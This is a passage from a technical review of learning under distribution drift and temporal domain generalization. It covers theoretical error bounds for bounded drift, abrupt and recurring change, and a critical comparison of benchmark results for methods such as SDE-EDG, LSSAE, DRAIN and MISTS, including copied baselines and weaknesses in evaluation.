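Learning theorists have studied bounded drift since the early 1990s, beginning with work by Helmbold and Long in 1991 and by Bartlett in 1992. In the usual setting, one labelled example arrives per step and the learner trains on the most recent $r$. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the trade-off. If each step changes the distribution by at most $\Delta$, the excess error over the best available classifier is, up to constants,

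$$\sqrt{\nu/r}+r\Delta.$$

Here $\nu$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. As with the averages in the random-walk example, a short window contains too little data and a long one includes outdated data. The best window has about $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ examples and gives an error on the order of $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$. For $\nu=10$ and $\Delta=0.0001$, that is a window of 1,000 examples, with both terms equal to 0.1. Making the drift eight times slower only halves the error. If we know only the limit on each step, this rate is the best possible, apart from constants.

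Choosing the window this way requires knowing $\Delta$. Mazzetto and Upfal remove that requirement with an algorithm that starts from the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares the last $r$ examples with the last $2r$ and stops when they differ by more than sampling noise would explain. The result is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, although the algorithm never estimates the drift. For classifiers, each comparison requires finding the best classifier on $2r$ points after flipping half of the labels, which is computationally hard for many families.

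The algorithm also uses a worst-case estimate of the sampling noise. For discrete distributions, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates that noise from the data, which can give a tighter bound.

The sum of the steps can greatly overstate how far the data have moved. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a case in which the labels in two small regions flip back and forth. Every step has size $\Delta$, but no past distribution is further than $\Delta$ from the current one. Their algorithm can use the whole history in this case, while a method that relies on the step limit would discard most of it.

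All these results bound the error on the current distribution. A guarantee for $h$ steps ahead has to add $h\Delta$ to the error rate, which gives the earlier bound again. Freund and Mansour's 1997 work on rapid drift in a constant direction, which Mazzetto and Upfal cite, is the closest this theory comes to extrapolation.

### Why the number of periods matters

More examples per period give a better estimate of each past state, but they do not add transitions. Suppose a hidden value moves at an unknown constant speed $v$, plus a random shock of variance $q$ in each period. With $T$ periods and $n$ measurements of noise variance $r$ in each, dividing the change between the first and last averages by $T-1$ estimates $v$ with variance

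$$\frac{q}{T-1}+\frac{2r}{n(T-1)^2}.$$

Only the second term depends on $n$. With $q=1$, $r=2$ and 15 periods, the variance is 0.092 for one measurement per period and 0.071 for a thousand, and more measurements barely reduce it further. With 150 periods, the variance is 0.007 even with one measurement per period.

Even if the past states are known exactly, the forecast $h$ steps ahead has variance

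$$hq+\frac{h^2q}{T-1}.$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the speed. In Qin and colleagues' 30-domain datasets, the first 15 domains are for training, so the last target domain is 15 steps after the last training domain. The variance there is $15q+16q$, so not knowing the speed about doubles it.

This calculation assumes that the model already has the right form and has only one number left to learn. An LSTM or a neural differential equation has to learn the form as well, from at most about 30 domains. Zeng and colleagues cite a result for time-series forecasting in which the error shrinks with the square root of the number of time points, so halving the error takes four times as many points.

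### Accuracy at longer horizons

Zeng and colleagues trained SDE-EDG on rotated digits with gaps of 5°, 10° or 20° between domains, and always tested it on angles from 130° to 180°.

| Gap | ERM, average | LSSAE, average | SDE-EDG, average | SDE-EDG at 130° | SDE-EDG at 180° | ERM at 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 44.3% | 47.3% | 54.4% | 75.6% | 44.1% | 41.0% |
| 10° | 43.6% | 46.4% | 52.6% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
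| 20° | 39.1% | 40.4% | 44.8% | 58.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The average for SDE-EDG falls by 1.8 points when the gap first doubles and by 7.8 when it doubles again. Part of the second drop is unrelated to learning the drift, since ERM, which ignores the order of the domains, also loses 4.5 points at the second doubling. If the training angles covered the same range each time, a wider gap also meant fewer domains and fewer images. SDE-EDG's lead over ERM, which better measures what SDE-EDG learns about the drift, shrinks from 10.1 points to 9.0 and then 5.7.

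Accuracy also falls as the angle increases in every row. With a gap of 10°, SDE-EDG is 18 points ahead of ERM at 130°, four steps after the last training domain, but about 4 points behind at 180°, nine steps after it. SDE-EDG is ahead at 180° only with the 5° gap.

How quickly a forecast fails depends on the kind of drift. On a synthetic boundary that turns by 12° per domain, SDE-EDG stays between 97.0% and 98.4% in all five target domains. On Circle, whose boundary is a half-circle, it scores at least 93% in the first six target domains, then 74%, 66%, 45% and 56% in the last four. On Sine, it falls from 99.0% to 42.3% over eight domains.

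An average over several horizons can hide how much accuracy differs between them. DRAIN's average on Sine is 71.3%, almost the same as SDE-EDG's 72.2%, but DRAIN's accuracy is 43.0% in the nearest target domain and 92.0% in the furthest.

### Abrupt change

Qin and colleagues tested a sudden change with Sine-C. The original Sine data has 24 domains, each covering 1/24 of the period of a sine curve that separates two classes. Sine-C reverses all the labels from the sixth domain onwards.

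| Dataset | ERM | LSSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Sine-C | 61.5% | 60.8% |

With the reversal, LSSAE scores 10.6 points lower, slightly below ERM. The reversal happens within the twelve training domains and every target domain keeps the reversed labels, so a method doesn't have to predict it. A method that detected the reversal and discarded the first five domains would have the ordinary Sine problem with the two labels swapped and seven training domains left.

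Qin and colleagues suggest that LSSAE fails because an abrupt change has no continuous pattern to learn. The design of its classifier may be just as important, because the label factor could not reverse the labels even if it detected the flip perfectly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

A change-point prior addresses the problem in the transition. With a small probability $\pi$, the state starts afresh instead of continuing from its last value:

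$$p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})=(1-\pi)\,N(z_{t-1},q)+\pi\,N(0,s^2).$$

If the state jumps from 0 to 10, a random walk with $q=1$ gives the jump a negative log-density of 50.9, so inference will spread it over several periods. Allowing jumps with probability $\pi=0.05$ and scale $s=10$ reduces this to 6.7, and lowers the log-density of ordinary small steps by only 0.05 nats. If Mazzetto and Upfal's window stops growing when it reaches data from before the change, it has a similar effect without a prior.

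In a regime-switching prior, a discrete variable $s_t$ selects one of several transition rules or classifiers, and a table gives the probability of each regime following another. For Sine-C, the regimes would be normal and reversed labels. If the labels later flipped back, the model could reuse the old classifier, whereas a change-point model would have to learn a new one. LSSAE's categorical label factor could serve as $s_t$ if each category had its own classifier weights.

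These priors make a model recover faster after a change, but they do not predict when the next one will come. With $\pi=0.05$, the chance of no change in the next six periods is 74%, so a forecast has to allow for a 26% chance of at least one. $\pi$ is also hard to estimate from the data. The training part of Sine-C contains one flip in eleven transitions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 41% for the probability of a flip. The chance of six periods without a flip could then be anything from 4% to 99%.

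### Recurring change

If the data follow a cycle, the most useful past domain may be an old one. Suppose the cycle has length $L$ and domains one cycle apart differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation. For any horizon up to $L$, a classifier from the same phase of the last cycle then has an error at most $\delta$ higher than in its own period. With $\delta=0.05$, the error six steps ahead rises by at most 0.05. If consecutive domains also differ by up to 0.05, the same bound for the most recent classifier is $6 \times 0.05 = 0.30$.

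Zeng and colleagues' results for the Caltran traffic camera show such a cycle. ERM scores 88–90% in target domains 26, 29 and 32 and 30–61% in the other seven, and the other methods peak in the same three domains. These are probably times with little traffic. Two baselines that, judging by their scores, give almost every image the same label reach 92–94% in these domains. Accuracy here depends more on the phase of the cycle than on the distance from the training period.

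A model can learn a yearly cycle only if its training data cover more than one year, because a single year of the cycle looks much like a one-time rise and fall. In the electricity-demand data that Bai and colleagues use, the drift is seasonal and each domain covers two weeks. The 29 training domains span 58 weeks, so only the last three repeat a season. The recurrence may still help pooled training, which includes data from the same season a year earlier. On these data, pooled training had a lower error than training on the last domain alone.

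An error in the estimated cycle length also builds up over time. If the true cycle lasts 12 months and the model estimates 12.5, the forecast is off by about a quarter of a cycle after six years. A model such as FreKoo++, which extrapolates cycles explicitly, therefore needs an accurate frequency as well as the right kind of transition.

### What the published bounds assume

The theorems published with DRAIN, SDE-EDG and FreKoo++ all promise more than bounded drift does, and each has to assume more about the future.

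| Bound | What it covers | Growth with the horizon | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded drift | Error of a fixed classifier | $h\varepsilon$ | Every step is at most $\varepsilon$ |
| DRAIN | Ranking of three methods | One step only | The learned transition is close to the true one |
| SDE-EDG | Risk over the next $L$ periods | $\sqrt{L}$ | The same stochastic equation continues |
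| FreKoo++ | Excess risk at any later date | Linear, or exponential if a mode grows | The same finite set of modes continues |

Bai and colleagues' theorem ranks DRAIN ahead of fine-tuning on each period in turn, and fine-tuning ahead of pooled training. The proof assumes that training brings the weights DRAIN generates closer to the best future weights than the last period's weights are, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove. The proof that fine-tuning beats pooled training also assumes that the drift keeps going in one direction.

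The ranking fails in some of the experiments. It is exactly reversed on the news articles. On the seasonal electricity data, DRAIN does best, but fine-tuning has an error of 27.3%, about four points higher than pooling.

The SDE-EDG bound is the model's prediction of its own risk plus a term that, for a loss between 0 and 1, is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{LB}$. Here $L$ is the number of periods ahead, and $B$ combines the error in fitting past movements with allowances for the model's flexibility and for sampling. With $B=0.04$, the term is at most 0.1 for one period and 0.3 for nine. Zeng and colleagues assume that the true process is a stochastic differential equation with the same noise function as the model's, and that the class proportions stay constant. Their proof also uses the error on past movements to bound the error on future ones, which is valid only if both come from the same distribution.

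The sampling term in $B$ shrinks as the total number of examples grows, regardless of how many domains they come from. One enormous domain would make it as small as hundreds of ordinary ones would, although Zeng and colleagues note that no amount of data from a single domain would be enough. The bound therefore does not account for the shortage of transitions between domains that their method is meant to address.

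Yu and colleagues include the horizon more explicitly. They assume that the best weights follow a fixed set of modes, apart from a bounded remainder, and that small changes in the compressed state cause only limited changes in the loss. If no mode grows, the error in extrapolating the modes after a time $\tau$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_b+B_{\text{dom}}\,\tau\,\varepsilon_\lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon_b$ is the total error in the modes at the last training date, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is the total error in their eigenvalues, and $B_{\text{dom}}$ limits their size. The mistaken cycle of 12.5 months contributes to the second part. If a mode grows by 5% per month, the bound multiplies its initial error by 3.2 over two years. None of this gives a usable horizon in advance, because the true modes are unknown and the theorem does not say how many periods it takes to estimate them.

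FreKoo++ penalises growing modes to avoid the exponential case. Removing that penalty raised the error on the continuous 2-Moons test from 1.3% to 2.5%, with a margin of 1.4 points, and made little difference on two real datasets.

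## What the benchmark comparisons show

Many of the methods described so far have been compared on the same six datasets, in versions that Qin and colleagues prepared in 2022. About the first half of the periods are for training, the next sixth for validation and the last third for testing.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Training, validation and test periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Which side of a circular boundary a point is on | 3,000 | 15, 5, 10 |
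| Sine | Which side of a sine curve a point is on | 2,280 | 12, 4, 8 |
| Rotated MNIST | Which digit an image shows | 70,000 | 10, 3, 6 |
| Portraits | Gender of a student in a yearbook | 37,921 | 19, 5, 10 |
| Caltran | Whether a traffic camera shows a vehicle | 5,450 | 19, 5, 10 |
| PowerSupply | Whether a record is from the morning or afternoon | 29,928 | 15, 5, 10 |

Circle and Sine are synthetic and very small, with about 100 points per period. Rotated MNIST applies an artificial drift to real handwritten digits. Only the last three datasets drift naturally.

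The comparisons use the validation periods only to choose settings, which leaves a gap between the training and test data. Each period in Portraits covers about three years, so the newest training portraits are about 16 years older than the first test portraits. Anyone deploying a classifier would first retrain it on the portraits from the gap.

The Caltran camera took a picture every three minutes and each period has about 160 pictures, so a period lasts only about eight hours if few pictures are missing. Every third period then covers the same part of the day. This would explain the regular peaks in accuracy described earlier, and it means that much of the "drift" in this dataset is the daily cycle.

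The rotated digits turn by 10° per period. The original description incorrectly gives 15°, and Zeng and colleagues repeat the error in theirs.

### Accuracy across methods

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over all test periods. The last four rows come from separate runs by Xie and colleagues, who used the same split but retrained the baselines.

| Method | Circle | Sine | Rotated MNIST | Portraits | Caltran | PowerSupply |
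|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.9 | 63.0 | 43.6 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| LSSAE | 73.8 | 71.4 | 46.4 | 89.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| DRAIN | 50.7 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 89.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| SDE-EDG | 81.5 | 72.2 | 52.6 | 89.6 | 71.3 | 75.7 |
| SYNC | 84.7 | 76.1 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| ERM, rerun | 49.3 | 62.7 | 41.6 | 87.9 | 61.2 | 70.8 |
| LSSAE, rerun | 63.5 | 68.4 | 45.3 | 88.9 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
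| DRAIN, rerun | 54.5 | 69.5 | 44.2 | – | – | 71.1 |
| MISTS | 62.7 | 78.2 | 47.5 | 89.2 | 70.2 | 71.4 |

MISTS can therefore be compared only with the reruns. On Circle, it scored 62.7%, close to the 63.5% from the rerun of LSSAE, though well below LSSAE's original 73.8%.

DRAIN is at a disadvantage here because it was built to predict one period ahead, and these tests go up to ten periods past the validation data. Yu and colleagues still define the evenly spaced version of the task as predicting only the next domain. The horizon and data split can affect accuracy more than the method does. DRAIN scored 92.5% on rotated digits in its original one-step test, but 43.8% here. Ordinary training scores 43.6% on the same dataset in this table and 92.1% in a 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, which used six training and three test periods. Sharing a dataset name therefore doesn't make accuracies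 from different papers comparable.

### Large gains on synthetic data, small ones on real data

LSSAE, SDE-EDG and SYNC beat ERM by 24, 32 and 35 points on Circle, but by only 1.3, 1.8 and 3.0 points on Portraits.

Part of the gap on Circle comes from the baselines failing completely. In each of the last five test periods, ERM and six other methods have exactly the same accuracy (47.8%, 41.9%, 41.7%, 54.2% and 47.8%), most likely because all seven give every point the same label and so score that class's share of the points. The points have moved to a region where the training data provide no boundary. A method that extrapolates at all can therefore gain a lot, but real data seldom leave the training region so completely.

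On the real datasets, methods that ignore the order of the domains achieve much of LSSAE's gain over ERM. Marginal transfer learning, which gives the classifier a summary of each domain's inputs, scores 89.0% on Portraits, 0.1 points below LSSAE. On Caltran, DIVA, a variational autoencoder that treats the domains as unordered, scores 69.2%, which is 2.9 points above ERM, while LSSAE is 4.3 points above ERM.

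SDE-EDG's 75.7% is the one apparent exception on PowerSupply. The 2025 paper that introduced SYNC lists 70.8% instead, although it gives the same SDE-EDG averages on the other five datasets. The reason for the difference is unclear. If the lower figure is right, no method in the table beats ERM on PowerSupply by even one point.

The seventh dataset in the SYNC comparison covers the popularity of news articles and has 24 monthly domains. SYNC scores 65.6% on it, ERM 65.9%, and MMD-LSAE, the 2023 successor to LSSAE, 66.4%. MMD-LSAE also scores higher than LSSAE on Circle (79.5%) and the digits (49.2%), and matches it on Sine (71.4%).

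### What the averages hide

Zeng and colleagues report an average of 75.4% for SDE-EDG and 65.4% for LSSAE over eight datasets. Of this 10-point lead, 6.1 points come from a single dataset, Rotated Gaussian, on which SDE-EDG scores 97.7% and LSSAE 48.7%. The inputs in this dataset have the same distribution in every period and only the decision boundary rotates, a change that LSSAE's label factor cannot represent. The average makes this weakness look like a general advantage of SDE-EDG.

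Without Rotated Gaussian, the lead is 4.4 points. The largest remaining difference is on OcularDisease, a set of eye photographs that Zeng and colleagues arranged by patient age. SDE-EDG scores 62.6% on it, LSSAE 52.3% and ERM 57.9%. CORAL, which matches feature statistics between domains and ignores their order, reaches 60.1%. SDE-EDG's error margins for single test periods are 6 to 9 points, so its 2.5-point lead over CORAL may be noise.

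On the six common datasets alone, SDE-EDG leads LSSAE by 3.4 points, or by 2.6 if its accuracy on PowerSupply is 70.8%.

The average for MISTS has a similar problem. Xie and colleagues report averages of 69.9% for MISTS and 67.0% for LSSAE over seven datasets, two of which are Sine and its variant with reversed labels. Without these two, MISTS's lead falls from 2.9 points to 0.7.

### Copied baselines

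The 2022 and 2024 papers report identical ERM results on all six datasets, including 54 accuracies for individual test periods and their margins of error. New training runs would not produce identical figures, so Zeng and colleagues evidently carried the results over. The same is true of LSSAE's results, and the SYNC comparison also has the same ERM averages.

Reusing published results saves computation and is reasonable if the rest of the setup stays the same, but here the encoders differ. Although Zeng and colleagues state that all methods share the same encoder and classifier, their encoder for Circle and Sine has layers of 32 units, while the one Qin and colleagues describe for the 2022 runs has layers of 512. With so few points per period, the smaller network may well overfit less, which could explain some of SDE-EDG's gain over the copied baselines.

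The copied results also contain an error. ERM's ten accuracies on Caltran average 63.8%, but both papers give the average as 66.3%. The 29.9% for the first test period looks suspicious, because the printed average would be correct if that accuracy were about 55%, which is close to the scores of several similar methods. The SYNC comparison lists 29.9% as ERM's accuracy in its worst period. If that figure is a misprint, ERM's worst result would be 50.5%, and part of the advantage over ERM in worst-case accuracy would disappear.

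The margins themselves say little about how reliable a ranking is. With about 1,000 records in a PowerSupply period and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error from sampling the test records alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{1000}} \approx 1.4\text{ points},$$

which is almost exactly the margin that the papers print. The margins thus seem to show how much the score would change with different test records. All methods face the same test records, however, so much of this error cancels when comparing them. The variation between training runs does not cancel.

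### A partial replication

The reruns by Xie and colleagues are the closest thing to an independent replication, although they also come from a paper that proposes a competing method. LSSAE again beats ERM on all six common datasets. On Circle, its lead shrinks from 23.9 points to 14.2, with a margin of 4.7 points on LSSAE's score. The differences are smaller on the other datasets, where LSSAE's rerun scores are 0.1 to 3.0 points below the originals.

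The reruns also reverse the order of LSSAE and ERM on the version of Sine with reversed labels. LSSAE was slightly behind in 2022 but is slightly ahead in the rerun (63.6% against 62.3%). LSSAE's score has a margin of 3.7 points, so neither result shows which method is better. DRAIN scores highest on this dataset at 71.0%, just ahead of MISTS at 70.1%.

Caltran is the only real dataset where a gain over ERM clearly exceeds the error margins. LSSAE gains 7.6 points there and MISTS gains 9.0, but Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and does not model time, also gains 4.9. On Portraits, ERM, LSSAE and MISTS are within 1.3 points of each other, and each has an error margin of at least 1.3 points.

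### Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues designed Wild-Time in 2022 to measure how much natural drift harms ordinary methods. Its five datasets consist of yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and scientific papers. In the main test, a model trains on all data before a fixed date and then predicts everything after it. In a second test, the data arrive as a stream, and accuracy is measured after each period on the next few periods.

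Performance fell by about 20% on average between held-out data from the training years and later data. Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation), domain generalisation, continual learning, self-supervised learning and model averaging. None closed the gap, and none consistently beat ordinary training across the datasets.

These results show that classifiers perform worse when real data drifts, and that making them generally more robust does not recover the loss. None of the 13 methods forecasts drift, so the results are not evidence against latent-variable models. Later work has tested drift models on the same data, usually with different splits.

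### Larger datasets and pretrained models

Liu and colleagues tested LSSAE and their own method, TEA, on four of the Wild-Time datasets, a version of the rotated digits, and two collections of dated photographs, CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100. Their comparison also includes DiWA, which averages the weights of several models and does not use time. The "last period" column gives results for a model trained on all the data and then on the latest period.

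| Dataset | ERM | LSSAE | Last period | DiWA | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 88.5% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Rotated digits | 92.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Satellite images | 59.8% | 48.7% | 60.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| CLEAR-10 | 81.2% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2% | 39.4% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 67.0% |
| News headlines | 71.5% | – | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
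| Scientific papers | 52.4% | – | 54.6% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

LSSAE does better than ERM on the portraits but 11 to 25 points worse on the three large image collections. It also takes longer to train, needing about 12 hours on the satellite images compared with 2.3 hours for ERM.

On CLEAR-10, ERM scores 80.8% in the first future period and 81.2% on average over all five, while LSSAE scores 55.6% and 55.7%. Accuracy hardly changes with time for either method, so LSSAE's deficit there has little to do with drift. LSSAE seems to be a worse image classifier to begin with, possibly because it has to reconstruct detailed photographs or because the settings suited it badly. This explanation differs from Liu and colleagues' conclusion that earlier drift models struggle with temporal shifts in large datasets.

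The "last period" column is the most important control in this table. On the yearbooks, training last on the latest period gives 7.0 of TEA's 7.5-point gain over ERM and scores 3.3 points higher than LSSAE. On the scientific papers, it gives 2.2 of the 2.9 points. It adds almost nothing on the CLEAR collections, as expected if they barely drift. The method Nasery and colleagues introduced in 2021 scores highest on the yearbooks, at 96.4%. Liu and colleagues had to omit its fine-tuning stage on the larger datasets because of the computing time.

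When the periods arrived one at a time, DRAIN beat ordinary incremental training on two of the seven datasets, by 0.3 points on the digits and 1.1 points on the satellite images. It was slightly behind on the other five. For the larger networks, it forecast only the last layer.

The 2026 paper *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* compares LoTiC with eight baselines on pretrained models of 66 million to 8 billion parameters. Its design avoids several of the problems above. All methods use the same data splits and training budgets, every experiment uses three random seeds, and the baselines include training on the last period only and fine-tuning on each period in turn. LoTiC ranks first in all five settings with artificial drift and in nine of the ten with real data, the exception being the classification of scientific papers with LLaMA-3. On a new task, continuing a news text,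 LoTiC improves a measure of overlap with the real continuation by up to 16.3%.

A method can rank first with only a small gain, such as the 0.3 points over pooled training on news headlines. When the tests use pretrained models, the "future" data may also not be new to the model, a possibility the older tests avoid. The headlines date from the 2010s, and LLaMA-3 was trained on large amounts of text from later years. It may already contain information about the test periods, which would help every method and leave less for a drift model to add.

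### What a convincing test would include

The papers behind the six-dataset table compare many methods that ignore time, but include no baseline trained only on recent data. Using only recent data is the simplest way to deal with drift, and if a drift model cannot beat that baseline, there is no evidence that its forecast is useful. The length of the recent window should be chosen on the validation periods, and every method should then be retrained with those periods included. For Caltran, a fair baseline would also use earlier pictures from the same part of the day. Shuffling the training periods, as Liu and colleagues did for TEA, would show how much a method gains from their order.

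Tests should start from several dates. A single split gives only one forecast per dataset, however many images the dataset contains. The training data in Portraits end in about 1965, during the decade when smiles briefly became narrower. A method that extends the latest trend could do badly from there and well from 1955 or 1975. With 34 periods, one could start after each period from the 15th to the 29th and always test on the next five. These 15 forecasts would overlap, so they would not be independent, but they would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the start date. The stream test in Wild-Time already works in a similar way.

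Researchers should also try the same number of settings for every method. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their test scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers pick the setting with the best test score, that score will on average be 1.9 points too high, which is more than most of the gains on Portraits and PowerSupply. Choosing settings on separate validation periods avoids this bias, but trying more settings still gives a method a better chance of finding a good one.

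Error bars should show how much the difference between two methods varies across repeated training runs and start dates. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, five runs per method give the difference a standard error of 0.9 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of several points. Confirming MISTS's 0.3-point lead over LSSAE on Portraits would take more than 160 runs of each method. For Circle and Sine, researchers could at least remove the error from small test sets by generating more test points.

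Comparisons also need results for each horizon, alongside a baseline for the same period. On Portraits, ERM's accuracy is 75.5% in the first test period and 93.4% in the fifth, so accuracy does not simply decline with time. SDE-EDG's accuracy rises and falls similarly, and its lead over ERM varies between 1.1 and 3.6 points. The lead is largest in three of the periods where ERM scores lowest, which neither the average nor a plot of SDE-EDG's accuracy alone would show.

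Finally, the test periods should be new. The SYNC comparison covers 21 methods on test data that researchers have used since 2022, so each new method could benefit from what had already worked on those data. For pretrained models, the test data should be newer than anything the model was trained on. Researchers could also publish their forecasts before the test period begins and score them once the labels arrive.
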